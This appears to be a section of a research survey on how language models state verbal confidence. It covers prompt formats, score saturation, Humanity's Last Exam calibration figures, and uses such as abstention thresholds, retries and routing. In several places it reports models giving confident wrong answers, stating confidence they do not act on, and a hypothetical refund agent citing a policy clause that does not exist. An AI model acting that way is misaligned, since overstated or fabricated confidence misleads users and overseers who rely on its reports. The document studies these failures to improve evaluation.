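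Some of the gain comes simply from scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the model do this, GPT-4.1's ECE on the multiple-choice sets rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then divided the probabilities by their total, ECE fell to 0.109, lower than with the requirement. On open questions, however, dividing afterwards gave a worse AUROC than asking the model for a proper distribution (0.674 against 0.718), so the model's own allocation helped there.

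Mathematics is an exception. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct for a distribution cut its accuracy from 73% to 67% and worsened its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298. Wang and colleagues suggest that a derivation normally leads to one answer and leaves few alternatives to list. A longer prompt about confidence can therefore make the answer worse, which is a good reason to report accuracy under each format.

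### The choice of scale

Dai and Wang tested confidence scales on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

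They then tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with the separation expected from the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means confidence captures all the available information. The 0 to 20 scale gave the best result for every model, but the gains over the 0 to 100 scale were modest, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

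The gain in calibration is less convincing. On the MMLU exam questions, the shorter scale lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. Most of the apparent improvement came from how the clustered scores fell into bins.

The models followed the scale only loosely when its ends were moved. On a scale from 60 to 100, they mostly kept to the top of the range, and GPT-5.2's efficiency dropped to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 18% of Gemini's were clearly outside the range. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five, which should not be so common if the model were placing its confidence on the scale it was given. Dai and Wang think the models produce these numbers so often because they are common in training text.

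The accuracy figures in this study may be too low. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 got 78% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, although GPT-4 had reached 93.6% on GSM8K problems in 2023. If their marking rejected correct answers, the models were less overconfident than they appear. The findings about clustering and replies outside the range are more reliable because they don't depend on marking.

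### When the number hardly varies

Small models show this clustering in an extreme form. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. One prompt asked for a percentage from 0 to 100 after the answer. Six of the seven models stated 95% or more on over 87% of the trials with a usable number. The average across all seven was 91.7%.

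Cacioli judged each set of scores with a validity rule adapted from personality tests, in which psychologists check whether responses are usable before interpreting them. The rule divides confidence into high (50% or more) and low. A set of scores is invalid if it contains fewer than three distinct values, or if over 95% of the scores are high or over 95% are low. Sets that pass face further checks, such as whether the model gave high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers. All seven models failed the initial check. Across more than 500 answers, two of them never stated confidence below 50%.

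This rule can fail models whose stated confidence is useful. Model C from the first section, which stated 95% when it was right and 85% when it was wrong, would fail because all its scores are above 50%, even though they separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. A model that was right 97% of the time and said so would also fail. The raw scores are therefore better evidence than the "invalid" label. They still reflect badly on these models, because five of the seven got only 59% to 76% of the questions right, and the AUROC across all seven was between 0.527 and 0.683.

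A simple calculation shows why such scores are beyond repair. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and states 95% on 92 of them. Suppose also that its eight lower scores all go to wrong answers, which is the best possible case. The other 22 wrong answers still have the same score as the 70 right ones, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{8}{30} \times 1 + \frac{22}{30} \times 0.5 \approx 0.63$$

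Rescaling can't separate answers that share a score, as with Model B, which gave every answer 60%. It could turn every 95% into 76%, the true accuracy of that group (70 out of 92), which would make ECE almost perfect but wouldn't help a user find the 22 errors. Cacioli therefore calls saturation a failure of validity rather than calibration, because the number doesn't measure which answers are likely to be right. Fixing that requires getting the number in a different way, such as through another prompt, repeated runs or the model's internal probabilities.

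One of the seven was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It failed too, but its confidence tended to be lower when its trace was longer (a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after allowing for question difficulty), so the little variation that remained was not just noise. Cacioli points out that difficult questions may both need more tokens and receive lower confidence.

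Asking for one of ten labelled classes did not help, and five models' accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to between 0.2% and 4.2%. The published prompt for this condition refers to "the answer above" but doesn't tell the model to answer the question, which may explain the drop. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues presented a similar list of classes in a follow-up, after the model had answered.

Cacioli limits the claim to these models, these prompts and this way of generating text. The models may have usable information about their own accuracy that a minimal prompt does not elicit. In fact, average confidence across the models was higher on easier questions, with a correlation of 0.50.

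Larger models can fail in the same way. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched off, stated a confidence of exactly 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions. Every non-reasoning model in that study got fewer than half of those questions right. When the same model used the ten labelled classes on the same questions, its stated confidence varied enough to analyse, so changing the format can sometimes make the measurement usable.

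### When no usable number comes back

Researchers usually drop replies in which they can't find a confidence figure. Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, first posted in May 2026, shows how much this can hide. They tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, using five versions of each question prompt and 500 questions per combination. They then asked for confidence as a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0, using the same follow-up prompt every time.

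Whether Mistral-7B gave a usable confidence figure in the follow-up depended on the question prompt. On SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, 99% of its replies were usable with one version of the prompt and 0.2% with another. The second version also fell below the researchers' minimum of 80% usable replies on the other four datasets, while three other versions met it in 12 of 15 cases. A single average of 60% to 70% for the whole model would have hidden this pattern. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lowest rate from 0.2% to 32%, still far below the minimum.

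In Cacioli's data, 18.8% of right answers had no usable confidence figure, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones. Dropping the replies without a figure therefore made the models look less accurate, and so more overconfident, than they were.

Among the usable replies, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro whether they were asked for a decimal or a percentage. When asked for a decimal, they stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage changed that gap by less than 10 points in four of the five models. The gap for the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 60 to 32 points, but only one version of the question prompt produced enough usable replies to calculate the new figure.

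### Does a rephrased request measure the same thing?

A model might be overconfident under every wording but still be more confident about the same questions each time. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

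If these formats measure the same thing, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. Before running the test, the researchers set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation. They found correlations of 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to pass, and −0.069 between numbers and the decision to pass.

Under the scoring rule, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects to score $p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$ points by answering, so it should pass only when $p$ is below two thirds. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 26.8% of the time. Either the stated number was not their real estimate, or they didn't use that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

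Part of this result is due to most of the numeric scores being 90 or higher, since a score that barely changes can't correlate strongly with anything. That doesn't explain the weak correlation between labels and passing, because neither format used the numbers. For these models, a result from one format is not evidence about another.

### How far this carries to frontier reasoning models

The worst failures come from small models. The studies by Cacioli, by Karmakar and Chatterjee, and by Ghosh and colleagues tested no models above 9 billion parameters, and nearly all their models answered without extended reasoning. Dai and Wang included two frontier models but prompted them without step-by-step reasoning, and one of them, GPT-5.2, doesn't reason by default. None of these studies covers the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

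Near-constant confidence is probably not universal among stronger models. GPT-5-mini had an average AUROC of 0.760 with a single stated confidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.937 in the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. A model can't get close to 0.937 if most of its wrong answers have the same stated confidence as its right ones, as the calculation above shows.

Reasoning models show milder versions of the problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, the model interrupted during its reasoning mostly chose one of the top two labels, and 98 or 99 when the scale ran from 0 to 99. The format also affected both reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested, although asking for a full distribution reduced the average Brier score by much less for GPT-5-mini (0.032) than for Qwen3-4B-Thinking (0.116). For now, it is reasonable to assume that frontier reasoning models will usually return a usable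 number, favour a few high values, and be most affected by format on questions they often get wrong. The assumption about usable numbers is the least tested.

### What a report needs to disclose

The model's name and an ECE figure are not enough to reproduce a result on verbal confidence. A report should also give:

- The full text and order of every prompt, including the prompt for the question itself.
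- The model version, reasoning setting, temperature and limit on reply length.
- Whether confidence came in the same reply or a follow-up, and whether the follow-up included the trace and presented the answer as the model's own.
- The scale or labels, and how the researchers converted them to probabilities.
- The rule for finding the number, with the share of unusable replies for each model, dataset and prompt, and separately for right and wrong answers.
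- The distribution of raw scores, including how many distinct values the model used and how often it gave the most common one.
- The rule for marking answers. On the same step-by-step replies to ARC-Challenge science questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured accuracy of 10% to 20% with one rule and 47% to 71% with another.
- The number and type of bins behind any ECE figure, and the average difference between confidence and accuracy, which shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.
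- Results from at least one other way of asking. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend changing the scale, the sentence form and the output format together.
- The complete replies, so that other researchers can extract the numbers and mark the answers again.

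## What does a benchmark's published calibration error show?

The main public record of stated confidence is the leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety run together. In December 2026 it had 55 entries, all with an accuracy figure and 53 with a calibration error based on the model's stated confidence. These errors have fallen a long way since early 2025, but much of the fall has a simpler explanation than models getting better at identifying their own wrong answers.

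### From prompt to score

Scale prompts each model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A judge model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and the confidence from the reply and compares the answer with the key. The judge's instructions, printed in the paper on *Humanity's Last Exam*, are to record a confidence of 100 if the reply contains none.

Scale then calculates the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It differs from ECE only in squaring each bin's gap before averaging and taking the square root at the end:

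$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Model C from the first section, which stated 95% on its six right answers and 85% on its four wrong ones, has an ECE of 0.37 but an RMS error of 0.54. HLE's errors are in percentage points, so Model C's RMS error would appear as 54.

Scale uses the default settings of code that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2022, but neither the leaderboard nor the paper states whether the bins have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers. Small bins add noise because accuracy over a few answers varies by chance. If each bin held 100 answers, of which about half were right, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 5 points.

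### A lower error without better self-knowledge

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, like Model A in the first section. Its calibration error is 90 minus its accuracy, so the error is 82 at 8% accuracy and 35 at 55% accuracy. The error falls because the model gets more answers right, but its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The last column of this table shows what each model's error would have been if it had always stated 90%. The April 2025 results come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Scale staff. The rest come from successive versions of the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard.

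| Model | Date of results | Accuracy (%) | Published error | Error if always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0 | 83 | 82 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | April 2025 | 13.4 | 80 | 77 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 18.1 | 57 | 72 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3 | 34 | 70 |
| Top entry | August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 54 |
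| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6 | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 44 |
| Second entry | December 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 44 |
| Top entry | December 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 35 |

The published calibration error fell by 44 points from o1 to the top entry of December 2026. If a model had always stated 90% confidence, its error would have fallen by 47 points over the same rise in accuracy. Half of the models in the table did no better than such a model.

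Calibration error doesn't depend only on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second entry of December 2026 have almost the same accuracy, but their errors are 51 and 20. Gemini's error is about what it would be if the model had stated 97% confidence every time, which fits Dai and Wang's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of their questions. The second entry must have been far less confident on average. An RMS error over all the answers can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so with an error of 20 and an accuracy of 46.5%, its mean confidence was at most about 67%.

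A lower calibration error helps anyone who takes a model's stated confidence at face value. But a model can achieve it by lowering its confidence in every answer, including the correct ones.

### Was o3 better calibrated, or only less confident?

Han and colleagues investigated this question because o3's calibration error was much lower than earlier models'. On HLE, o1's mean confidence was 93%, while o3's was 55%, with its confidence scores spread almost evenly between 0 and 100.

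The baseline for each model kept its answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100. With random scores, o3's error was 36, and with its own it was 34, which was not a significant improvement. The other three models did significantly worse than random, because random scores average 50% and their own averaged 77% or more. Han and colleagues plotted o3's accuracy at each level of confidence and saw no strong relation between the two. Most of the improvement from 83 to 34 therefore came from o3 stating lower confidence overall, with little sign that it gave lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong.

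They then tested the same models on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, where nearly every answer is right and a calibrated model should nearly always be confident:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

o3 had the lowest error of the four on HLE, but here it has by far the highest. Its tendency to state lower confidence helped on questions it mostly got wrong and hurt on questions it mostly got right. o1 has an excellent error here because its constant 100% happens to be close to its accuracy.

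A small change to the prompt also had a large effect. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence score as well as their answer, o3 gave no explanation but stopped giving scores below 50%. Its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. HLE uses one fixed prompt, so its calibration errors describe a model's behaviour under that prompt.

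All four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K, with o3's mean confidence falling from 84% to 55% and o4-mini's from 99% to 77%. This shows some ability to tell a hard set of questions from an easy one, but that is a much weaker ability than identifying which answers within HLE are wrong.

### The same error can hide opposite models

The leaderboard doesn't report a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, and calibration error doesn't measure it. For example, two hypothetical models could each get 46.5% of HLE right and have a calibration error of 20. If one states 66.5% confidence on every question, its AUROC is 0.5 and its stated confidence doesn't help a user find its mistakes. If the other states 100% on every right answer and about 27% on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1.0 and a user can identify every mistake from its stated confidence.

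The published pair of figures, 46.5 and 20, fits either model. Scale already has each answer's confidence and mark, so it could calculate AUROC without rerunning the models. Publishing mean confidence for every entry would also help, because the calibration error doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. On HLE, overconfidence is usually a safe guess, but it will become less safe as accuracy rises.

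### A bin seems to be missing

The April 2025 figures contain an oddity. o1's mean confidence was 93% and its accuracy 8.0%, a difference of 85 points, but its published error is 83. An RMS error over all the answers can't be smaller than that difference:

$$\sqrt{\sum_m w_m d_m^2} \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m d_m\Bigr| = \bigl|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr|$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of answers in bin $m$ and $d_m$ is the gap in that bin. The errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also too small, by more than rounding can explain. For o3, the difference is 34.7 and the error is 34, and rounding could explain that discrepancy.

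The random baseline offers a second check, because its error can be worked out in advance. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has no relation to correctness, then for a model with accuracy $a$ the mean squared gap is

$$\int_0^1 (c-a)^2\,dc = \tfrac{1}{3} - a + a^2$$

apart from a very small reduction due to binning. The square root of this is well above every published baseline. The fit becomes close if one leaves out the 7% of answers with the highest confidence but still divides by the total number of answers:

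| Model | Expected error, all answers | Expected error, top 7% left out | Published baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 | 45 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 47 | 41 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 43 | 38 | 39 |
| o3 | 41 | 36 | 36 |

The 7% was chosen to fit the published figures, but that single value brings all four baselines to within a point of them. It would also lower o1's error from 85 to about 82, close to the published 83. The most likely explanation is that the scoring code skips the last bin, which holds the most confident answers. This is an inference from the published numbers, and a different mistake in the calculation could produce a similar pattern.

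If it is right, the effect is small for a model that gives nearly every answer the same high confidence score. The effect is larger for a model like o3, whose scores vary widely, because the missing answers have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. If o3's most confident 7% of answers were right about as often as the rest, including them would raise its calibration error from 34 to about 40. The random baseline would also rise, from 36 to 41, so o3 would still not clearly beat random numbers. Differences of a few points between models on the leaderboard are too small to mean much.

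### When a model refuses to answer

Counting a missing confidence as 100 was probably harmless when nearly every reply stated a confidence, but it matters more for a model that refuses some questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions in independent tests and still scored 53%, the highest result at that time.

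Under HLE's rule, a refusal with no stated confidence becomes a wrong answer given with complete certainty. If 9% of a model's replies were like this and the rest were perfectly calibrated, with none of them at 100%, its calibration error would be

$$\sqrt{0.09 \times 1^2} = 0.30$$

or 30 points. A model that declined to answer would look badly overconfident, although it had made no claim at all. If the code does skip the most confident 7%, most of these refusals would drop out and the error would be about 14. Either way, the figure would say little about the confidence the model actually stated. Publishing the share of refusals, and the error without them, would solve the problem.

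### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

HLE's organisers wanted questions that were too hard for the models of the time, so they first tested every submission on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer went on to human review only if those models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test, and human reviewers then cut the number further.

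This filter makes the tested models look overconfident even if they are not. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 submitted questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. The filter removes those 700 and keeps the other 300. If the model later gives the same answers with the same confidence, its accuracy on the benchmark is zero and its calibration error is 70 percentage points.

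The effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions, but they may still make some of the same mistakes as the older models. A model could in principle compensate by recognising that a question looks like a trap, but the requested format includes no indication that the questions were selected this way.

In Scale's first results, models had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%, a pattern Scale describes as strong evidence of confabulation. The models did give confident wrong answers, but the questions were selected for difficulty, so the results don't show how often the same models would do this on other questions. On GSM8K, o1's calibration error was only 4.

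### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident, as they did in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) could be incorrect. The benchmark's organisers responded with their own review, which found that experts disagreed with 18% of answers, or 25% with a single reviewer. Their more general estimate of expert disagreement for the benchmark is 15.4%. Disagreement between experts doesn't always mean that the key is wrong, so these rates are not directly comparable with FutureHouse's.

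The filter probably made this problem worse. When a question's answer key is wrong, the organisers' test marks a model's correct answer as a failure, and the question moves on to human reviewers, who have to catch the mistake in a specialised subject.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, that the mistakes are spread evenly, and that a model never matches a wrong answer by accident. Its true accuracy is then its measured accuracy divided by 0.846. For o1, this raises accuracy from 8.0% to 9.5%, which barely affects its calibration error of 83. For the top entry of December 2026, it raises accuracy from 54.8% to 64.8%, so up to about 10 points of that model's calibration error of 39 could come from the answer key. A model that was always right and always stated 100% confidence would still have a measured calibration error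 of about 15.

### Newer versions and other benchmarks

In response to these problems, the Center for AI Safety released an updated HLE-Rolling on September 17, 2026, which it has corrected over the past year with help from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. These changes should reduce the number of wrong answer keys, but harder questions also lower accuracy and so raise the calibration error of any overconfident model. Calibration errors on HLE-Rolling and the original HLE are therefore not comparable.

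HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, came out five days later. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% of them right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. A model with 80.2% accuracy that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 10 percentage points. A low error on this version would therefore be even weaker evidence than on the original that a model's stated confidence tracks which of its answers are right.

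Calibration is also missing from some current model comparisons. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, includes HLE-Diamond in its main index but scores it on accuracy alone, and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Another part of that index, AA-Omniscience, scores accuracy separately and rewards models for avoiding false answers, but doesn't use a stated confidence percentage. In December 2026, Scale's own leaderboard marked Sonnet 5.5 as new and gave its accuracy as 46.1%, but gave no figure for its calibration error.

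HLE's method of asking for confidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in 2024. They found that repeated sampling on SimpleQA gave better-calibrated confidence than asking for a number. Han and colleagues considered using repeated sampling on difficult reasoning questions, but estimated that it would take 100 times the computation of a normal evaluation. Like HLE, BrowseComp, a test of web research covered in the next section, uses stated confidence.

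## What do people and systems do with the number?

Some papers use stated confidence only to report a model's calibration error. In other settings, it can determine whether a system gives an answer, which of several answers the system keeps, whether a question goes to a stronger model or a person, and whether anybody checks an agent's finished work. Sometimes a user sees the number and has to judge how much to trust it.

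Researchers have tested these uses in experiments, but evidence about how common they are in commercial products is mostly anecdotal. tianpan.co's *Your Model's Confidence Score Is a Vibe, Not a Probability* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that may issue a refund only if the model reports at least 90% confidence. The model reports 95% and the agent issues the refund, although the policy clause used to justify it doesn't exist. The post criticizes teams for relying on such thresholds because the number looks like a probability, without measuring how often it is right.

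The team can easily check the gate if it can find out which refunds were justified. Suppose it reviews 100 refunds that passed. If the stated confidence of 90% were accurate, about 90 would be justified, and the count would rarely fall below 84 by chance. A count of 60 would show that the gate doesn't work as intended.

### Answering only above a threshold

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a different scoring rule, which the prompt tells the model in advance. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

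$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points and the expected score is $4p - 3$. Answering with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and answering with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 text gives this penalty as 2 by mistake.)

If a model's stated confidence is 90% but it is right 60% of the time, it still answers, because 90% is above the threshold. Its average score is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per answer, which is worse than if it had not answered.

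Model C from the first section loses the same number of points, even though its confidence ranks its answers perfectly. Its two confidence scores, 95% and 85%, are both above the 75% cut-off, so it answers every question. Raising the cut-off to 90% would change its result from −0.6 to +0.6 points per question. A cut-off calculated directly from the penalty for a mistake therefore needs calibrated confidence, at least near the cut-off. Good discrimination is enough if marked answers are available for choosing the cut-off.

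*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the proposal, includes a test on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, which gives a model the same incentives as a penalty for errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With a penalty equivalent to 1 point, their scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

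Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as a declined one, so it can favour a model that makes many more errors. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the smaller model o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, also a smaller model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, the same answers would score about −2.1 per question for o4-mini and −0.5 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

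Those models never had to state their confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to decide whether to answer and to give a confidence score, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models still answered almost everything, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

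The researchers then worked out what would have happened if a program had made the decision, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. These are results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty:

| Model | Mean confidence | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
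| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that stated confidence is often useful but that models don't use it. The program does lose far less, but every score is still below zero, which is the score for never answering. Any rule that declined more often on questions this hard would have cut the losses, so the gain alone is weak evidence that the confidence scores identify the right answers. It is better evidence for having a program, not the model, apply the threshold.

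### Choosing among several runs

A system that runs a model several times on one question can keep the answer with the highest stated confidence. The best-known setting for this is BrowseComp, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version, also reports calibration error, using five equal-width bins. Five bins is coarse for models that tend to state high confidence, since every answer rated above 80% falls into the same bin.

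*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an agent's stated confidence to decide when to stop searching on BrowseComp. After each search, the agent gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it starts again, up to ten times. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the most confident answer. The researchers set the threshold on separate questions, choosing the lowest score above which accuracy beat the overall average by a fixed percentage. In one variant, each new attempt also receives the earlier low-confidence answers and an instruction to give a different one.

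The scores were badly calibrated. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on only 53% of the answers it rated from 90 to 94. But the scores were still informative, because accuracy was close to zero for answers scored below 70 and more than twice the overall average for those scored above 95. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
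|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
| Majority vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Retry until confident | 52.1% (3.76) | 41.3% (5.67) |
| Retry, ruling out earlier answers | 54.5% (3.87) | 41.8% (5.72) |
| Right answer in at least one of ten attempts | 70.3% (10) | 68.6% (10) |

Retrying beat a plain majority vote while using roughly half as many attempts or fewer. As the last row shows, DeepSeek-V3.1 found the right answer at least once in ten attempts on 69% of questions, but the best confidence method returned it on only 42%. Some of that difference comes from confident wrong answers, which end the search early or win the final comparison.

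Telling a model to rule out its earlier low-confidence answers can make it discard a correct one, because a low-confidence answer may be right. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 51.1% right at the first attempt. Ruling out its earlier answers raised this to 54.3%, but starting over raised it to 59.2% and a majority vote to 59.9%. The instruction probably makes more accurate models abandon correct answers more often.

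Choosing among runs requires only discrimination, since subtracting 30 points from every score wouldn't change which run is chosen. But the scores must discriminate between answers to the same question, which an ordinary AUROC doesn't measure separately. An estimator that judges only how hard the question is, like the one Xia and colleagues simulated, would give every run the same score, so it couldn't help choose among them. It could still help decide whether to stop or retry, because that decision depends on comparing one question with another.

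The result may not carry over to agents with different instructions. Ou and colleagues told their agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. The agents could therefore report a failed search only through the confidence score, which may help explain why low scores predicted wrong answers so well.

### Passing a question to a stronger model or a person

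Routing uses confidence to save money. A small model answers every question, and the system keeps the answers whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the other questions to a larger model. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the stronger Qwen3.7-Flash on 4,828 mathematics questions. They had trained several versions of the small model with different methods that reward accurate confidence. Some versions first went through CalibSFT, a training stage that spreads confidence over more of the scale.

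They used half of the questions to choose a threshold and the other half to test it. The worst outcome in routing is a question that the small model keeps and gets wrong when the stronger one would have got it right. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that, with 95% confidence, kept such cases to 2% of all questions. The results are averages over ten random splits:

| Small model's training | Questions sent on | Stronger model's tokens saved | Final accuracy |
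|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 45.9% | 23.3% | 83.3% |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 39.2% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 5.6% | 82.6% |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 33.3% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 0.6% | 82.6% |
| CoCA after CalibSFT | 51.2% | 33.1% | 82.4% |
| None (send everything) | 100% | 0% | 82.6% |

Accuracy is about the same in every row, but the token savings differ. With RLCR, the small model kept 54% of the questions but saved only 23% of the stronger model's tokens, probably because it kept the easy ones, which the stronger model would have answered briefly. The savings don't account for the compute used to run the small model on every question.

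DCPO and CoCA show how routing fails. Halving the tolerance from 2% to 1% did not change how many questions either of them sent to the stronger model. The likely cause is that many answers share the same confidence value. DCPO gave a single value to 59% of its answers on these benchmarks, and a threshold cannot separate answers with the same value, so if too many of them are wrong, all of them go to the stronger model.

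The same researchers measured how many answers a model could keep without exceeding a set error rate, which fits the case where a person handles the rest. With a 10% limit on the mathematics questions, the RLCR model kept 31%, which would leave a person with more than two thirds of the questions. With CalibSFT first, it kept 63%, and a perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On general reasoning questions outside the training domain, the limit was 20%. Without CalibSFT first, none of the five training methods produced a model with a usable threshold, so a person would have had to handle every question. Even with CalibSFT, the models kept only 17% to 23% of the answers, compared with 54.5% for a perfect ranking.

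Like choosing among runs, routing needs discrimination, but it also needs questions with answers marked right or wrong, which are used to set the threshold. Without them, a team has to take the stated confidence at face value, so it needs calibration too. For example, the rule "ask a person when confidence is below 50%" would almost never apply to the three small open models that Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the models' responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also clustered at high values.

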